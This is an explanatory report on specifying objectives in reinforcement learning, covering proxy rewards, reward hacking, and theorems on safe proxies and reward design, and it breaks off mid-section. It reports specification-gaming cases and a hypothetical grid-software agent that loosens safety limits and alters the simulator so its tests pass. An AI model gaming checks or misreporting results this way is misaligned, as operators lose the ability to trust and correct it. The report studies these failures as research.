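# Specifying objectives in reinforcement learning, and whether a learned objective can exceed its designers' understanding

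## What an objective is in reinforcement learning and who supplies it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes its behaviour to raise later scores. Researchers have trained game-playing systems, robots and large language models (the programs behind chatbots) this way. Somebody always has to decide what the number measures. The difficulty of turning what people want into something a machine can maximise is called the specification problem.

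The problem gets worse when designers want a system to outperform people, because they must then reward results that they could not produce themselves and may not be able to judge. One proposal is delegation, in which a model does some or all of the work of writing, learning or applying the objective. Researchers disagree about how much this achieves. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that learned rewards and written principles only shift the difficulty to the specification.

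### Agents, rewards and returns

The learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each time step, the environment is in some state, such as a position on a chessboard, and the agent picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and a reward function turns what happened into a number, the reward. The agent picks its actions using a rule called its policy, written π, and training consists of changing the policy.

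What counts is the reward over the whole run, so an agent may do well to accept a poor step now for a better one later. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, defines the return from time *t* as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where *r* is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come. Chance usually plays a part, both in the environment and in the policy, so the agent maximises the average return over all the ways a run might go:

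$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

This expected return is the objective. More generally, a learning system's objective is whatever its training maximises.

For example, a robot in a maze might earn a reward of 1 for getting out and 0 at every other step. With γ at 0.99, an exit after 15 steps is worth 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, and an exit after 17 steps is worth about 0.84 (the figures are Murphy's). If the 15-step route crosses a ledge where the robot falls one time in ten, ending the run with no reward, that route's expected return is 0.9 × 0.86, or about 0.77, and the best policy is to take the longer route. With γ at 0.9, the ledge route becomes the better one, at about 0.185 against 0.167 for the safe route. The reward function is the same, but the designer who chose 0.9 has decided, perhaps without noticing, that saving two steps is worth a one-in-ten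 chance of a fall.

All of this assumes that a goal can be expressed as a sum of numbers. Researchers call this assumption the reward hypothesis. As Murphy notes, whether it is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

### The intended objective and the proxy

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a briefing for policymakers, use the example of a robot that carries a mug. Its designers want it to move the mug to a new place reasonably soon, without breaking anything. This is the intended objective, and it may exist only in their heads. The designers train the robot on a proxy objective, a mathematical expression that might encourage it to keep its distance from other objects and penalise it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The robot's behaviour may then reveal a gap between the two objectives.

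Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy objective without doing what the designers intended. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues use the title as their term for this behavior. They had collected around 60 examples by then.

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The company was training agents on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, for an internal benchmark of racing games. Most players think the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well an agent raced.

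The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It learned to turn in a large circle, timing its passes to hit each target just as the target reappeared. While doing this, it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course in the normal way.

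The learning algorithm had worked as it should. The agent was superhuman by the proxy objective but worse by the intended one than a beginner who barely finishes the race. The score alone would not have shown this, so somebody had to watch the boat. A better algorithm would not have helped. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strong learner may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one misses, so accurate specification matters more as algorithms improve. Researchers use the term overoptimisation for training that optimises a proxy objective so far that results by the intended objective get worse.

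Training can also leave a system with goals other than its training objective, and these may only show in situations unlike those in training. This is a separate problem that can arise even when the objective is right. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) discusses it as inner alignment.

### Where an objective can come from

OpenAI proposed several remedies for the boat: let the agent learn from human players, have people rate its runs, or train it on many similar games so that it picks up a common-sense idea of what racing games are for. The post also warned about the last of these. An agent that had learned from many games that leaving the road costs little might carry that lesson into a setting where leaving the road is serious. All the remedies take the objective from somewhere other than the game's score, and the possible sources are by now fairly numerous:

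- A programmer can write the reward function in code. In one task that Krakovna and colleagues describe, the designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over.
- The rules of a game can supply it, as in Go, where the program needs only to know who won.
- People can demonstrate the task. The agent then imitates them, or infers from their behaviour what reward they were after.
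- People can compare two results and say which is better. A reward model, a network trained to predict such judgements, then supplies the reward. Rudner and Toner mention a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from hundreds of such comparisons, in which people watched two clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip.
- A verifier can check the answer. In mathematics it may compare the final answer with a known one, and in programming it may run a set of tests. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
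- A judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's output, can work from written principles or a checklist. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls its principles a constitution.

A person still supplies something in every case, even if it is only the choice of game, the test suite or the judge's prompt. When designers have several candidate reward functions, someone must also supply a selection criterion, which is the measure used to make the final comparison between the candidates or the agents trained on them.

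### Scoring actions and scoring outcomes

Imitation learning scores an agent on how closely its actions match a demonstrator's, so someone has to know the right actions already. This is not much of an obstacle for driving a car. But designers often want a machine because it can work at a speed, scale or complexity that people cannot manage, and Rudner and Toner observe that people have nothing to demonstrate in those cases.

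An outcome-based objective scores results regardless of how they were achieved, so nobody needs to know the right action. Murphy gives this as one reason to train language models with reinforcement learning as well as on human-written answers, because it could let the models do better than any examples people can write.

The drawback of an objective that scores only the result is that it leaves the means open. This allowed DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, to play the now famous Move 37, which surprised experts and proved pivotal. The objective in CoastRunners similarly allowed the boat to circle in a lagoon instead of finishing the race. Krakovna and colleagues put desirable and undesirable surprises on a single spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell them apart.

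Designers can restrict how an agent reaches its goal by rewarding steps along the way. This often has a practical benefit, because an agent rewarded only at the end may explore for a very long time before it receives any reward. But someone must again know which steps are good, and the extra rewards create loopholes of their own. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of playing the match. Designers face a similar choice when training language models on mathematics, where they can reward the final answer or each line of working. Models that score the working give the learner more frequent feedback, but they are typically harder to train.

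### Checking and producing

An outcome-based objective still needs someone or something that can recognise a good outcome. Much of the hope for supervising superhuman systems therefore depends on the claim that checking a result is often easier than producing it.

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding one. Recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, as *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) explains, yet checking a proposed pair takes a split second. For other tasks, checking is harder. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a proposal that people should eat only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose this, but it would take years to find out whether the diet benefits a general population.

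The difference in difficulty between producing an answer and checking one depends partly on how many answers are correct. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) considers a question with exactly one correct answer. Anyone who can solve it can also check a proposed answer, by solving the question and comparing. Someone who can only check answers may have to try candidates one by one until one passes. As the number of correct answers grows, producing one gets easier, but the checker has to tell all of them apart from the incorrect ones, which may be difficult.

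Measurements on current tasks mostly show that checking an answer is easier than producing one. In research tasks that require searching the web, *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted the tool calls that models made to find an answer and to check one. Checking took fewer calls on most of the tasks, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three language models write solutions to hard mathematics problems and then mark their own steps, and compared their marks with those of human annotators. On all but a few problems, all three marked a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A model that approved every step would have marked correctly exactly the share it had written correctly, so only the margin above that share reflects real checking. Because the comparison relied on human marks,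 the result covers only mathematics that people can still mark.

Outside mathematics and code, there is often no exact check, so a verifier can only judge quality approximately, which limits how much it helps with objectives. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that selecting outputs by such a judgement raises their expected quality but does not guarantee that any one output is correct.

The agent may also learn to exploit the checker. Krakovna and colleagues note that people often find it easier to evaluate an outcome than to specify one, then describe a simulated hand that learned a grasping task from human evaluations. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The evaluators could easily judge genuine attempts at grasping, but training produced attempts that were hard to judge.

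The comparison between checking and producing assumes that the standard already exists. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) distinguishes judging, which applies a specification, from writing the specification, which is a kind of producing. A model that grades well against someone else's checklist may still write a poor one, so evidence that models grade well does not show whether they can write the objective.

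### Three ways to exceed the designers

Reward models let an agent learn tasks that people can evaluate but cannot demonstrate. Kenton and colleagues then ask about tasks that people cannot even evaluate, where it starts to matter what "exceeding the designers' understanding" means.

Exceeding the designers' understanding can mean outperforming them, as AlphaGo did when it played move 37. Its designers did not need to be able to find that move, because they could see who won, and specifying the objective required no understanding beyond the rules of Go. Superhuman play is therefore not evidence that an objective exceeds anyone's understanding in a deeper sense.

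Exceeding the designers in judgement requires more, because the objective must rank results better than they can, by their own standard. For example, a reward model might mark down a long proof because of a gap on page forty that the designers had missed. They wanted valid proofs all along and would agree about the gap once someone pointed it out. The backflip robot's learned reward comes close to this but falls short. People could not easily have written a formula for a good backflip, but they could see which clip looked better, so the reward exceeded only what they could specify, not what they could judge.

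An objective that exceeds its designers' understanding of values embodies a standard they do not yet hold. Suppose that factory owners in 1820 had somehow trained a planning system whose objective marked down any plan that employed children, which the owners thought perfectly proper. Kenton and colleagues list "informed preferences", roughly what people would want if they knew more, among the things a system might aim at. Such an aim leaves room for this kind of disagreement but does not provide a way to settle it. The designers with the faulty proof can check page forty, but the factory owners have nothing comparable to check. To them, an objective with better values than their own looks much like a mistaken one, because both rank the plans in an order they would reject.

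## Theorems on writing an objective for a very capable agent

Most mathematical work on objectives starts from some objective that the designers intend, whether or not their values are right. It covers whether a reward function can express that objective and what happens when a very capable agent maximises an imperfect version of it.

### What a reward can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward the reward hypothesis, the assumption that rewards can express any goal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for this to be true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The preferences also cover gambles, such as a coin flip between two histories. A reward function can express the goal exactly when the preferences satisfy five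 axioms:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the designer either prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: a designer who prefers A to B still does so when the same chance of C replaces part of each.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor that depends only on that step.

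The first four axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and they are enough to give every history a utility. A designer could then reward each step with the change in utility it brings, but calculating that change may require remembering everything that has happened so far. With the temporal axiom added, the reward can depend on the latest step alone, and such a reward is called Markov.

Some reasonable goals break these axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function cannot represent values that people regard as incomparable, because completeness requires every pair of options to be comparable. Safety limits can break independence. For example, a delivery firm might want the fastest service with an accident risk of at most 1 percent. It prefers a slow route with no risk to a fast route with a 2 percent risk, because the fast route is over the limit.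 But if each route is mixed half and half with a third route that is very slow and has no risk, the mixture containing the fast route has a risk of exactly 1 percent. The firm now prefers that mixture, because it is within the limit and faster than the other. This reversal violates independence, so no reward function can represent the firm's preferences.

When designers set a goal for a separate agent, the axioms apply to preferences over what the designers observe. The simulated hand that hovered in front of the camera shows why this matters, because its evaluators rated what they could see.

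How easily a reward expresses a goal also depends on what counts as a goal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that designers who want one particular behaviour can always specify it with a reward of +1 for the right action and −1 for any other. But they must then know the right action in every state, and an outcome-based objective is meant to avoid that requirement.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, let the designer name a set of acceptable policies instead, and proved that no Markov reward captures some of these sets. Their simplest interesting example has two states and two actions. To make it concrete, suppose a robot alternates between two rooms and presses a red or a green button in each. The designer wants different colours in the two rooms and does not mind which goes where. Write *r*₁ and *g*₁ for the rewards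 for red and green in the first room, and *r*₂ and *g*₂ for those in the second. Over one round trip, the two acceptable policies earn

$$r_1 + \gamma g_2 \quad \text{and} \quad g_1 + \gamma r_2,$$

and the two unacceptable ones, all red and all green, earn

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 \quad \text{and} \quad g_1 + \gamma g_2.$$

The two acceptable policies together earn the same total as the two unacceptable ones, whatever rewards the designer picks, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

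Abel and colleagues sampled sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, no reward could express some of the sets. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. The designer can easily fix the robot's problem by recording the last colour pressed in the state and rewarding a change of colour. Limits on what rewards can express are therefore often a reason to describe the state more fully. Designers face a harder problem when they cannot list everything they want.

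### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes, each of which increases people's utility. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another. The designer gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot maximizes it.

Their example is a system that recommends content and affects four attributes, which are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Two are enough to show the effect. Let *A* be revenue and *W* well-being, with utility equal to *A* + *W* and resources limiting *A*² + *W*² to at most 100. Suppose the system starts at *A* = 2.8 and *W* = 9.6, for a utility of 12.4, and its proxy is revenue alone. Trading well-being for revenue at first raises utility,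 which peaks at about 14.1 when both attributes are about 7.1. But the system continues until revenue is 10 and well-being is 0, and utility falls to 10, below its starting value (own arithmetic).

The loss in this example is modest because well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss has no limit under two conditions. The main one is that no attribute can rise or fall forever while the state of the world stays both possible and tolerable. This typically holds when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before, or takes more resources to produce. The other is that some attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. Any fixed proxy that omits even one attribute then eventually pushes utility below any given level, regardless of the algorithm the robot uses.

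For example, suppose the system divides a fixed total of 10 between revenue and well-being, each attribute *x* contributes 1 − e^(−x) to utility, and well-being can go negative. An even split gives a utility of 1.99. Moving everything to revenue gives 1.00. If the system lowers well-being to −5 to raise revenue to 15, utility is −146, and at −10 it is about −22,000 (own arithmetic). By then, extra revenue adds almost nothing to utility, but every unit still counts in full toward the proxy.

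How far this applies to real systems depends on how low the missing attributes can go and whether anything stops the agent before it reaches the extremes.

### Proxies that can never mislead

A more cautious designer might look for a proxy that is safe to maximise however far the agent goes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define one. Let *J* be the expected return under the intended objective and *J̃* the expected return under the proxy. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

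$$\tilde J(\pi) > \tilde J(\pi') \quad \text{but} \quad J(\pi) < J(\pi').$$

A proxy is unhackable if raising the proxy return can never lower the intended return.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean.

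The proxy, which was unhackable before, becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. A policy that always cleans just the attic scores 1 under both the proxy and the owner's values. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten scores 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the owner's values (own arithmetic). The second policy gives up a little cleaning that the proxy counts in exchange for a lot that it doesn't, so it scores lower under the proxy even though it is better for the owner.

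Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose from all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable in only two cases: it ranks every policy exactly as the intended objective does, or one of the two objectives gives every policy the same score. Restricting the agent to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or to nearly deterministic ones, does not help. But if the set of policies is finite and the policies differ in behaviour, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

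Designers therefore cannot safely reward a narrow task and expect the agent to respect their wider values. The narrow reward is hackable as a proxy for those values, although a hackable proxy does not always lead to reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies that training would hardly ever find. For example, designers would rank solving climate change above clean dishes, but an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change.

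*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser test. It takes a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the intended objective under that policy. The proxy is hackable only if maximising it leads to worse results than the base policy. A proxy for traffic control would fail this test if maximising it made commutes longer than they are with human drivers, but not if it merely missed the best possible commute. An imperfect proxy can therefore be good enough.

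### How much a safe proxy must contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measure this in bits. In their model, the designer has an intended reward function *r\**, which gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. They call this kind of outcome-based objective consequentialist. The designer sends the agent a message about *r\**, such as code, a written constitution or a set of human comparisons, and the agent builds a proxy *r̂* from it. The agent then learns how the world works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

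The mutual information *I*(*r\**; *r̂*) is the number of bits that the proxy carries about the intended reward. A proxy produced from a message of fixed length *k* bits cannot carry more than *k* bits about the intended reward, whoever processes the message. A language model that turns a short prompt into a reward function therefore cannot create information about what the designer wants. It may add knowledge of human preferences from its training data, but that knowledge then counts as part of the message.

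The paper defines catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. In the first, an agent acts with no knowledge of either the world or the designer's wishes, like a robot controlled by an untrained network. Such a robot would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The best expected result from acting this way is the contemporary value, *V*₀. In the second, a superintelligent robot maximises a reward function unrelated to the designer's wishes. It would do everything in its power to reach high-scoring outcomes, which may look nothing like the world as we know it. The best expected result in this case is the primordial value, *V̄*. Assuming that *V̄* is close to zero and *V*₀ is well above it, the paper sets a safety threshold *V*† between the two and calls results below *V*† catastrophic.

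Their example of such a failure is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. The agent's proxy objective rewards few outages and good results in periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The operators could patch this flaw once they knew about it, but the concern is that there are too many possible flaws to list in advance.

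Their main theorem gives the least information that a proxy must carry for the expected result to reach the threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger \log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{b} + (1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-b}\right]$$

Here the baseline *b* equals the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the corresponding result. The expression in brackets, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, roughly measures how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. It grows only logarithmically as *b* shrinks.

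The number *p* is the highest attainability of any outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the world can bring it about, averaged over the worlds that might be real. Attainability matters because a single good outcome is of little use to an agent that cannot reach it. The proxy must also rank the alternatives correctly, so that the agent has a safe outcome it can reach in whichever world it finds itself. If each outcome's attainability is one in a million, the agent would expect to go through about a million safe outcomes before finding one it could reach.

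### A toy case, step by step

The paper explains the result with a simplified case, shown here with example numbers. Suppose there are infinitely many outcomes. Each is safe with probability 0.01, independently of the rest, and each is attainable with probability one in a million. A safe outcome is worth 1 to the designer and an unsafe one 0. Each policy leads to one attainable outcome, and 60 percent of policies lead to safe ones. The designer wants the agent to reach a safe outcome at least half the time, so the threshold is 0.5.

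1. Sort the outcomes at random into a million groups, and let the world pick one group. Only the outcomes in that group are attainable, so each outcome still has a one-in-a-million chance.
2. The agent goes to whichever outcome in that group has the highest proxy reward. In effect, the proxy contains a million answers, one for each group, and the designer does not know which of them the agent will use.
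3. With no information about the designer's wishes, each answer is safe with probability 0.01. Raising this to 0.5 takes at least 2.33 bits. Making the answer certain to be safe would take 6.64 bits.
4. The groups have no outcomes in common and the rewards are independent, so information about one group is no help with another. Nor can the designer save by concentrating on some groups. Making half of them certain and ignoring the rest would cost about 3.3 bits per group on average.

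The total is about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes (own arithmetic), about the size of a short novel in plain text. A designer who communicates only by comparing pairs of outcomes would need to make at least 2.3 million comparisons, because each one conveys at most one bit.

### What "prohibitive" requires

Marklund and colleagues call the amount of information that a safe proxy needs "prohibitive", but 290 kilobytes is clearly not prohibitive. The table shows how the minimum changes with the baseline and the attainability when the threshold stays at 0.5 (all values are this report's own calculations).

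| Baseline *b* | Attainability *p* | Minimum information | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 10 | 23 bits | 3 bytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits | 290 kilobytes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 in a million | 9.0 million bits | 1.1 megabytes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1 in a million | 165 million bits | 21 megabytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion bits | 290 megabytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits | 290 gigabytes |

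The requirement depends mostly on attainability. With a baseline of 0.01, it reaches one terabyte when attainability is about one in 3.4 trillion. If attainability stays at one in a million, it reaches a terabyte only when the baseline is a decimal point followed by about 4.8 million zeros. Developers may be able to supply even a terabyte, since they already train language models on terabytes of human writing, although only some of that information concerns what people want.

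The estimates for the coding agent are much larger. The paper suggests that specifying one outcome, a full record of future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of such outcomes. But picking out a safe outcome can take far fewer bits than writing one out. If one record in a thousand were safe, about ten bits would be enough to identify a safe one, however long the records were. The paper's estimate therefore requires safe records to be almost unimaginably rare.

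This could be true of complete records, most of which would be meaningless noise. Any exact record is also very hard to produce, because the agent does not control what its users type, so an attainability far below one in a trillion is plausible at this level of detail. The theorem's assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes is much less plausible, because two records that differ by one typing error would then have unrelated values. The case for "prohibitive" therefore depends on how far an agent can generalise from one outcome to another.

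### Generalising from one outcome to another

The paper acknowledges this limitation and proves a second theorem to address it. This theorem divides the outcomes into cells and assumes that the agent knows the division. Every outcome in a cell has the same value to the designer, while the values of different cells remain independent. The agent can therefore generalise perfectly within a cell but not at all between cells. The bound has the same form as before, except that *p* is now the attainability of the most attainable cell.

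They argue that this changes little. If the world is deterministic and similar outcomes are equally attainable, then in any given world the agent can reach either every outcome in a cell or none of them, so reaching the cell is exactly as hard as reaching a single outcome in it.

This is plausible for small cells, such as a set of logs that differ only in spelling, but doubtful for large ones, such as the set of all futures in which the grid runs normally for a year. The agent may be unable to produce any particular one of these futures, because it does not control the weather or the customers, but a capable agent could probably reach some future in the cell in most worlds. The bound depends on the most attainable cell, so one cell like this is enough to weaken it. With a cell attainability of one in ten, the minimum falls to 23 bits.

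The theorem gives an amount of information that is necessary but may not be sufficient, so a safe proxy can be hard to write even when this minimum is low. The theorem also assumes that the agent already knows where one cell ends and the next begins. In practice, someone has to define what "runs normally" covers, since the coding agent that loosened the safety limits did keep the outage count down. Much of the difficulty of specification may lie in drawing these boundaries.

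Both theorems also assume that what the designer wants is independent of which outcomes are attainable. This assumption is questionable too, because people have long arranged the world to suit themselves, so an agent that studied it would find evidence of what they like.

### Holding the agent back

The danger in the model comes from competence, so another option is to limit the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that a limited agent can do some good with even a very poor proxy. They start from the policies that do best without any knowledge of the world or the designer's wishes, and give each of them equal probability. The agent then chooses new probabilities *P* to maximise

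$$\lambda \times (\text{expected proxy reward}) - d_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0),$$

where *P*₀ is the starting distribution and the second term penalises distance from it. The number λ measures how hard the agent optimises. For any positive number of bits, however small, there is a proxy carrying no more than that and a value of λ for which the expected result beats the contemporary value *V*₀. The only condition is that some of the starting policies may turn out better than others in the real world.

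The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the intended reward plus random noise. When λ is zero, the agent ignores the proxy. As λ rises from zero, the agent shifts some probability towards policies that score higher on the proxy. These policies are slightly better on average because the noise is unbiased. The gain is initially proportional to how much the starting policies differ in true value. If the agent optimises much harder, it may start to select policies for their noise instead.

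The authors call this Goldilocks' Law. Developers already apply versions of it when they keep a language model close to its pretrained form during reinforcement learning or stop training early. The theorem establishes that a good setting exists, but it does not provide a way to find it or predict the size of the gain, and experimenters have had to measure the point of overoptimisation separately for each system. The authors accept that limiting an agent also limits its value, and a designer who wanted results beyond human ability might have to give up some of them.

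Developers usually train a system for a limited time and then deploy it with its parameters frozen, so it does not explicitly maximise anything once in use. The paper leaves open whether such a system behaves as if it were maximising an outcome-based objective, so it is unclear whether the theorems apply to it.

### Changing the objective along the way

The theorem's remaining assumption is that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about the world. In the toy case, this assumption accounts for almost all the bits the proxy needs. The proxy needs a million answers only because nobody knows in advance which group of outcomes will be attainable. If the designer could wait until the agent had found out, one answer would be enough, and the minimum would drop from 2.33 million bits to 2.33 bits (own arithmetic).

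Marklund and colleagues respond to this problem by proposing an agent that keeps learning what people want, so that it does not need a complete objective at the start. The designer can correct the objective after watching what the agent does, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it may also find evidence of the designer's wishes in the world. They do not prove that this prevents catastrophe, and leave that question to future research. Abel and colleagues give another reason to wait before fixing the objective. They show that even if a task can be expressed by some reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them, so a designer may need to know where the agent will work before choosing one.

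Some guarantees cover objectives that change. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a policy that maximises the repaired proxy does no worse than a reference policy, which is the test that *Correlated Proxies* proposes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the human replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time naming the attributes that matter most in the current state of the world. In the recommender example, the human would switch from revenue to well-being once well-being had become scarcer. They prove that utility then keeps rising until the attributes matter equally, or nearly so.

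This guarantee requires the robot to change the world slowly enough for the human to respond, and to leave the human free to change the objective. The robot must also not waste resources, since one that destroyed a great deal of well-being for a tiny amount of revenue could do unlimited harm between two updates to the objective. With such a robot, the human can guarantee nothing better than switching it off immediately and gaining nothing. The human must also be able to tell from the current state which attributes matter most, which may not be possible when people cannot evaluate the robot's results.

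## Theorems on learning an objective or delegating it

Designers who cannot write a good objective can delegate part of the work to a machine, which might search through candidate reward functions, infer what people want from their behavior, or build an objective from instructions and text. These methods still depend on something that people supply, and the mathematical results help identify what it is.

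### Searching for a reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the search into a mathematical problem, which researchers now call the reward design problem. The designer supplies a range of worlds, a space of candidate reward functions, a learner and a selection criterion. They call the criterion a fitness function because they have evolution in mind. To test a candidate, the designer lets a fresh learner spend a whole lifetime in one of the worlds with that candidate as its reward, then scores the lifetime by the criterion. The best candidate has the highest average score:

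$$r_{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r), E\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

Here 𝓡 is the space of candidates, *E* is a world drawn from the distribution *P*, *h* is the history that the learner *A* produces in that world when its reward is *r*, and *F* is the criterion. The learner receives only *r*.

Using the designer's own criterion as the reward can work very badly. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment where this happened with a simulated bird that was rewarded for eating worms. The bird lives on a three-by-three grid of three corridors, with one worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the bird can see it only from the same square. The bird learns a model of its world and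 plans with it, but it treats its current observation as the whole state, so it has no record of which corridors it has just found empty. The criterion is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps.

The candidate rewards combine two quantities. The first is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise. The second rewards novelty and equals 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. When the reward covered eating alone, the bird ate 1.09 worms on average, while a bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The next worm is always in a different corridor, but the bird's model predicted food where it had found food before, and the bird got stuck. The best reward in the search gave eating a weight of 0.147 and novelty a weight of 0.989. With this reward, the bird ate 408.7 worms. The novelty term kept it touring the corridors, which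 partly made up for its lack of memory.

This reward is a hackable proxy under Skalse and colleagues' definition, because a bird that toured the grid and never ate would score higher than one that ate now and then but mostly stood still. The reward works because this learner, in these worlds, does not end up touring without eating.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, compared the forgetful bird with one that remembers where it has looked. Over 200,000 steps, the bird with a memory ate 0.115 worms per step, and the forgetful bird with the best reward ate 0.075, about 65 percent as many. They also tested a bird that can see the worm but can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. From some squares, food is eight steps away. Birds that planned fewer than eight steps did better with a novelty term in their reward, which in some cases helped as much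 as two extra steps of planning. Once a bird could plan eight steps ahead, no reward did better than the criterion.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this holds generally, so that the benefit of a separate reward shrinks as the agent becomes less limited. If they are right, reward design mainly corrects for a learner's weaknesses and would do little for a very capable one. The best reward for such an agent would be the criterion itself, and any mistake in the criterion would carry over into the agent's behaviour.

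### What the search leaves to the designer

A search over reward functions can discover useful means that the fitness criterion does not include. In another experiment from *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, an agent earned a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry, but it could not eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best hunger-only reward also penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04. Some rewards kept the agent free of thirst much more of the time, but the agent then spent so long getting water that it ate too little.

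In a third experiment, the agent found food in boxes, and in one version the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function still rewarded opening them, so the agent had already learned to open them when the food appeared.

Drinking and opening boxes are both means of getting food, and the criterion *F* counted only food. If the designers had also cared about the agent's comfort but left it out of *F*, the search would still have kept whichever reward led to the most eating, however uncomfortable the agent became. The same applies when a language model writes the candidate rewards, as in the later system Eureka, because people still supply the measure that compares them.

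The search also has to apply the criterion to thousands of simulated lifetimes. This is quick when the criterion counts worms, but it would take very long if people had to judge each lifetime carefully.

Reward functions can evolve without an explicit score to rank them. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) simulates agents that inherit their parents' reward functions with mutations, learn during their lifetimes, and die of hunger or old age. The rules of birth and death determine which reward functions spread. The researchers wrote those rules, so they still chose the selection pressure, though less directly.

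### Inferring what people want

Designers can also try to infer an objective from what people do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Most versions assume that people choose what is best for them, either always or with some random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as forgetting things or giving in to temptation, which makes their objectives harder to infer.

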